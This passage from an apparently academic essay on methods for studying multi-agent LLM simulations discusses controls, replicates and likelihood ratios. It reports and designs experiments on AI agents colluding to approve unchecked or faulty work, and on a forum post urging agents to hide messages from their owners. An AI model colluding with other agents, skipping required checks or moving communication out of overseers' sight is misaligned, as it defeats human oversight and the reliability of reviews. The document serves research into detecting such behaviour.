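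This is a general problem. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that a simulation can offer a sufficient explanation but not a necessary one, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The best response is to remove the proposed mechanism and also to check that it operated. Liu and colleagues checked whether the mechanism operated in a simulated neighbourhood, where they told households that getting to know new neighbours left them "thinking better of them". They expected more contact between groups to reduce the difference in how often white and Black households moved away. But households directed only 34 per cent of their main actions towards neighbours, compared with 43 per cent without the sentence. The difference in departures hardly changed, but because contact had not increased, the experiment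 provides little evidence about its effect.

A claim about a stable tendency needs to include the conditions under which the tendency holds. Every pair in Cahyono's experiment stopped colluding when it lost its memory, so a critic could fairly attribute the tendency to the memory rather than the model. The claim should therefore be that after a period of reward for accepting summaries, these models often keep accepting them when the reward ends. This is still useful to know because deployed agents also have memories. However, Cahyono restarted only pairs that had begun to collude within ten rewarded episodes, and slower pairs might have given up the habit more easily.

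The premise about deployment can fail in the most ways, because a change of language or group size can reverse or remove an effect. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations in 16 languages, in which instructions intended to make agents safer worked in English with all three models tested but backfired in Japanese with Llama. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three sellers raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 per cent and five by 3 per cent. No experiment can match every deployment, but a researcher can find out which differences matter and generalise from the mechanism instead of the percentage. A company can't use Cahyono's results to predict how often its agents will collude, but it has reason to look for rules that its agents can't follow, and to clear the agents' memories after fixing such a rule.

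### From a group's pattern to an individual's tendency

Researchers often have only a group-level result, such as the share of agents that cooperated, and want to infer how each agent tends to behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) tested this inference by rerunning a large human experiment with language models as the players. In the human experiment, hundreds of participants played repeated rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. A player earned 7 units from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. The agents played in the same networks with the same payoffs.

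Of nine open-weight models, Llama 4 came closest to the human results, so the researchers used it for the main comparison. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. The agents also reproduced the main finding of the human experiment, that it made little difference to cooperation whether the network was a regular grid or had a few highly connected players. Although the group results were similar, individual agents did not behave like individual people.

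| Fixed network | Average cooperation, people | Average cooperation, agents | Spread between people | Spread between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates. On the grid, some people cooperated much more than others, while most agents were close to the average. The agents' willingness to cooperate also usually depended more steeply than people's on how many neighbours had just cooperated. After an agent on the grid had defected, this relationship ran in the opposite direction to the one in the human data. The pattern of responses was the same in 20 repeated runs, so it was not an accident of a single run.

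The group-level agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose Llama 4 from nine models for doing best on that measure. The test of individual behaviour was more informative because Llama 4 had not been selected to pass it. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, some of the group-level and individual measures came closer to the human data, but the agents still responded to their neighbours differently from humans.

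A group's average behaviour does not reveal what its members would do in a new situation. Two populations could both cooperate a third of the time, but the members of one might react more strongly to their neighbours. If a few players started to defect constantly, cooperation might collapse in that population and survive in the other. A developer who knew only the averages could not predict this difference. Most researchers already limit their claims to collective patterns. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) found that 18 of the 21 papers it reviewed did so.

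A group can even settle on an option that its members individually disfavour. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) ran the naming game with two words in populations of many sizes. For the pair "her" and "his", agents based on four models had nearly identical individual preferences, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". With another pair, Llama agents individually preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that pressure to conform could hold a population to an opinion it would not otherwise adopt, but only with some models and some pairs of opinions.

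Researchers who want to attribute a property to a model need to observe individual agents as well as groups. They should test how single agents respond to the situations that arose in the group, with the group's accumulated history in memory, because an agent with an empty memory may behave quite differently.

### Five claims and their controls

Not every study has to establish all five premises. A researcher might make any of these claims about the agents in Cahyono's experiment:

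- **X can happen.** Agents can accept unchecked work.
- **X happens at some rate.** Under these conditions, pairs accept unchecked work in 83 per cent of episodes.
- **Interaction causes X.** Agents accept more unchecked work because they deal with one another.
- **The model tends towards X.** Agents based on this model accept unchecked work across many tasks and prompts.
- **X will occur in deployed systems.** Companies that use this model to review code will have the same problem.

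| Control | X can happen | X happens at some rate | Interaction causes X | The model tends towards X | X will occur in deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log and a check that X occurred | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| No human influence during the run | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Helps |
| Instructions that don't ask for X | Helps | Helps | Helps | Needed | Helps |
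| Replicates | Unnecessary | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Control world without interaction | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Needed | Needed | Helps |
| Varied prompts and tasks | Unnecessary | Helps | Helps | Needed | Needed |
| Test for evaluation awareness | Unnecessary | Helps | Helps | Needed | Needed |
| Conditions like those of deployment | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Helps | Needed |
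| Measure of continuing novelty | Unnecessary | Helps | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Helps |

Some entries in the table depend on the claim's wording. In the table, "X can happen" means that agents can do X without a person directing them during the run. If the claim is instead that agents will do X when somebody tells them to, human influence is part of the experiment. It is also part of deployment, where some users will give harmful instructions. A study of deployed systems should therefore record human influence but need not exclude it. A measure of novelty matters mainly when the deployed system will run for much longer than the test.

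Even a claim that an outcome is possible matters for systems that run very often. If the outcome occurs once in 10,000 runs, a company that makes 100,000 similar runs should expect about ten cases.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

One run can be enough to show that X can happen, but a claim of safety needs many runs. The likelihood ratio makes this difference precise. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

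Suppose that X, if it is possible at all, occurs in one run in ten, and that a faulty record makes X appear to occur in one run in a thousand. Observing X once then gives a likelihood ratio of about 100 in favour of "X can happen". The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the reliability of the record, not on the number of runs. If one run in ten contained such an error, the ratio would be only about 2.

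A run without X has a probability of 1 if X never happens and 0.95 if X happens in 5 per cent of runs, so it favours the first claim by a ratio of only 1.05. After 59 runs without X, the ratio is about 21. The same arithmetic gave the upper limit of 5 per cent for a behaviour that never appears in 59 runs.

#### An example with human prompting

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A post on a forum for AI agents urges them to hide their messages from their owners. A researcher wants to know whether the model tends to write such posts without being told to, and initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it does, or odds of 1 to 4.

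If the model has this tendency, there is a 50 per cent chance that some agent will write such a post within a week. There is also an 80 per cent chance that some person will order one, whether or not the model has the tendency. In a sealed copy of the forum, where only an undetected leak could let a person in, that chance is 2 per cent. On the open forum, if the tendency exists, the probability of seeing at least one such post is

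1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9.

| | Open forum | Sealed forum |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the post if the model has the tendency | 90% | 51% |
| Chance of the post if it doesn't | 80% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 25.5 |
| Probability of the tendency after seeing the post | 22% | 86% |

After seeing the same post, the researcher thinks the tendency is unlikely in one case and likely in the other. Observing the open forum for longer hardly helps. Even if such a post appeared in each of five independent weeks, the probability of the tendency would rise only to 31 per cent.

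The seal can be imperfect. With these numbers, the post makes the tendency more likely than not once the chance of human prompting falls below one in seven. If no such post appears for a week, the probability of the tendency drops to 11 per cent in both forums, because anyone who might have prompted a post evidently didn't. Human prompting therefore weakens the evidence from what agents appear to do, but not from a week without such a post.

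### A study of collusion in groups

A single agent cannot collude, so a study testing whether agents collude more in groups than alone needs to measure an act that agents can perform in both conditions. Cahyono tried using prices in two simulated markets but abandoned them because fresh agents did not compete by default, which left no competitive baseline for comparison. Profit is also a poor measure. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could message one another, but they often made less profit overall when they did.

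*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful example to follow. It studied teams of agents dividing up work, and compared each team with and without a private channel between two of its agents, without telling either to collude. Across 19 models, with ten random seeds each, an LLM judge scored the conversations 0.51 points higher for collusion, on a scale from 0 to 5, when the channel existed. But the agents' actions did not reliably favour the pair. The pair's average gain was 0.31 (95 per cent interval −0.52 to 1.19), and 11 of the 19 models showed some gain, when about half would do so by chance.

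Even the higher scores are hard to interpret. The judge's instructions listed secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so it may have scored conversations higher because they were private. One of the paper's examples of unprompted collusion is a message in which an agent says which task it will take and suggests avoiding duplicates, which could be ordinary cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel. The following design tries to avoid these problems.

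#### The world and its controls

Four agents work in an inspection office for 20 rounds. Each round, every agent submits a prepared report and inspects a colleague's. A quarter of the reports contain a fault visible only in an attached file. The rule is to open the file before approving a report. An inspector loses one point for opening a file, and an agent earns three points whenever a colleague approves its report. Agents can always follow the rule, unlike in Cahyono's game.

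The main outcome is the share of faulty reports that inspectors approve without opening the file. Five conditions use the same model, reports and instructions:

| Condition | Set-up | What a difference from the full group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Full group | Four agents inspect one another and can talk in private | – |
| Public group | Everyone can read every message | The effect of privacy |
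| Silent group | Agents see verdicts but write private notes instead of messages | The effect of talking |
| Recorded colleagues | One agent receives reports, messages and verdicts from another full group | The effect of being able to influence colleagues |
| Solitary | One agent inspects reports and writes private notes, while a program that follows the rule inspects its reports | The total effect of having colleagues |

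A solitary agent can still save a point by skipping the file. Subtracting this ordinary shirking leaves the effect of the group. The private notes keep the amount of writing similar, so a difference between the conditions can't come simply from writing more.

The full group might also do worse because laziness spreads, which would not be collusion. To distinguish the two, the researchers should check whether agents skip the file more often when inspecting colleagues who skipped theirs. They could compare that rate with the rate in the same records after shuffling the inspectors' names.

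The main study needs a pilot first. In the pilot, solitary agents must open most files but not all, so that the outcome can move in either direction. The outcome should also rise clearly when researchers tell a group to maximise its members' joint points. If it doesn't, researchers can conclude little from a negative result in the main study.

#### The log and the judge

The software logs every prompt, message, file opening, verdict and failed call, and saves the state of the simulated world after each round. It must count an unreadable verdict as missing. The program that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used recorded cooperation if a model's reply was still unreadable after ten attempts. This never happened with their main model, but a similar default of "approve" here would record collusion that hadn't occurred. Nobody communicates with the agents during a run.

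The main outcome doesn't require a judge, but a judge can look for explicit agreements to skip inspections. In *Colosseum*, three people rated 36 transcripts, and the judge's ranking matched theirs much better on whether collusion had occurred than on attempts to influence or manipulate others. In the inspection study, two people would read 200 transcripts, half of which the judge had flagged, without knowing the condition or which messages were private. The judge would see the same unlabelled text. The researchers would report agreements and actions separately, because agents may plan to collude and then not do it.

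#### The number of runs

Ten runs per condition would probably be too few. Nakamura and colleagues repeated their test with 50 seeds for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, and found that the private channel did help the pair. The average gain was 0.29 times the standard deviation of the differences between matched runs. A study needs about 95 matched pairs of runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size with a standard two-sided test. The true effect may be smaller, because the team chose this model for its large initial results.

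The inspection study would therefore use 100 matched sets. Each set would contain one world for each of the three group conditions and four worlds for each of the two single-agent conditions, one per office role. Within each set, the researchers would average the four agents in each condition and calculate the difference between the full group and the solitary agents. If the 100 differences had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95 per cent interval for their average would extend about 4 points either way.

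This adds up to 1,100 small worlds and 40,000 inspections. At three model calls per inspection, that is 120,000 calls, less than twice the number of actions in the five published Emergence World runs. Because group size can change the result, the researchers should then repeat the main comparison with two and eight agents. A positive result would support the claim that interaction causes agents based on this model to approve more faulty work in this office. The researchers would also have to vary the task and the prompts to support any claim about the model in general.

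### Objections to control

In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) object to simulations like this inspection office, with fixed tasks and narrow measures, because they leave out what makes societies worth studying. Agents are unlikely to form coalitions, renegotiate values or see their institutions break down if the designer has decided in advance what they may do. Chen and colleagues describe unpredictability as "not a flaw to be controlled but a feature to be embraced", and would treat even failures such as faulty memory as opportunities for research.

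A study designed to measure X will usually find only X or its absence, so a field that ran only narrow experiments would miss the dangers nobody had thought of. However, many controls don't restrict what agents can do. Researchers can repeat a run, log it and save its state, and they can run a shadow population beside the real one without affecting it. Channon ran Geb, which had no set task, twenty times and used a shadow population. Researchers can let an open world run, notice something unexpected and then design a narrow experiment to explain it.

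Claiming that an outcome is unpredictable also requires replicates. One surprising history may only show that the researchers failed to foresee something that happens every time. The objection still applies to events that depend so heavily on a long history that they never recur. Researchers can show that such an event happened and use branches to study its causes, but they can't estimate how often it would happen in fresh worlds.

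Another objection is that sealed worlds are the wrong place to look for evidence. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that designers build simulations to elicit social behaviour by giving agents goals, memories and a social setting. Agents on Moltbook had little more than a checklist, and their social interactions were correspondingly shallow. Real deployments also contain spam, careless owners and people with bad intentions. If somebody uses an agent to organise a fraud, the fraud harms its victims whether the agent or its owner had the idea.

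This argument is strong for claims about harm in deployed systems, which require observing live platforms. It doesn't help with claims about what causes the harm or what the model tends to do, and a company needs to know both before deciding whether to retrain the model or restrict its users. Moltbook also resembles only some deployments. A hospital's scheduling agents have assigned goals and shared records, so a controlled simulation may resemble their situation more than a public forum does.

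Researchers can sometimes have both control and realism. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes how social media companies change their ranking or moderation rules on live platforms and observe the effects under natural conditions. The operators of an agent forum could introduce a new rule in half of its communities, chosen at random. They would have to compare whole communities, since agents in the same community influence each other. Agents active in several communities would blur the difference between those with the rule and those without it. The main drawback for outside researchers is needing the platform's permission.

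The last objection is cost, which recent studies have largely overcome for small worlds. Cahyono reported 1,325 runs in a single-author paper, and all the experiments in *Colosseum* cost about $2,000. Flint and colleagues made a table of how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible short history, then simulated 1,000 runs per condition by drawing choices from the table without calling the model again. This method works only when agents have few options and short memories. Even *Colosseum* limited its 50-seed test to one model to save money.

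The cost of repeated runs is much harder to avoid for worlds that run for months. Nobody can make 100 replicates of a society like OpenLife, whose agents spent twelve weeks on the real internet. Ye and colleagues suggest matching the amount of checking to the strength of the claim, which here means claiming less. One long, well-recorded run can show what is possible, and short branches can test particular explanations. If a company can't afford enough runs to support a claim that its agents are safe, the cost explains the missing evidence but doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.
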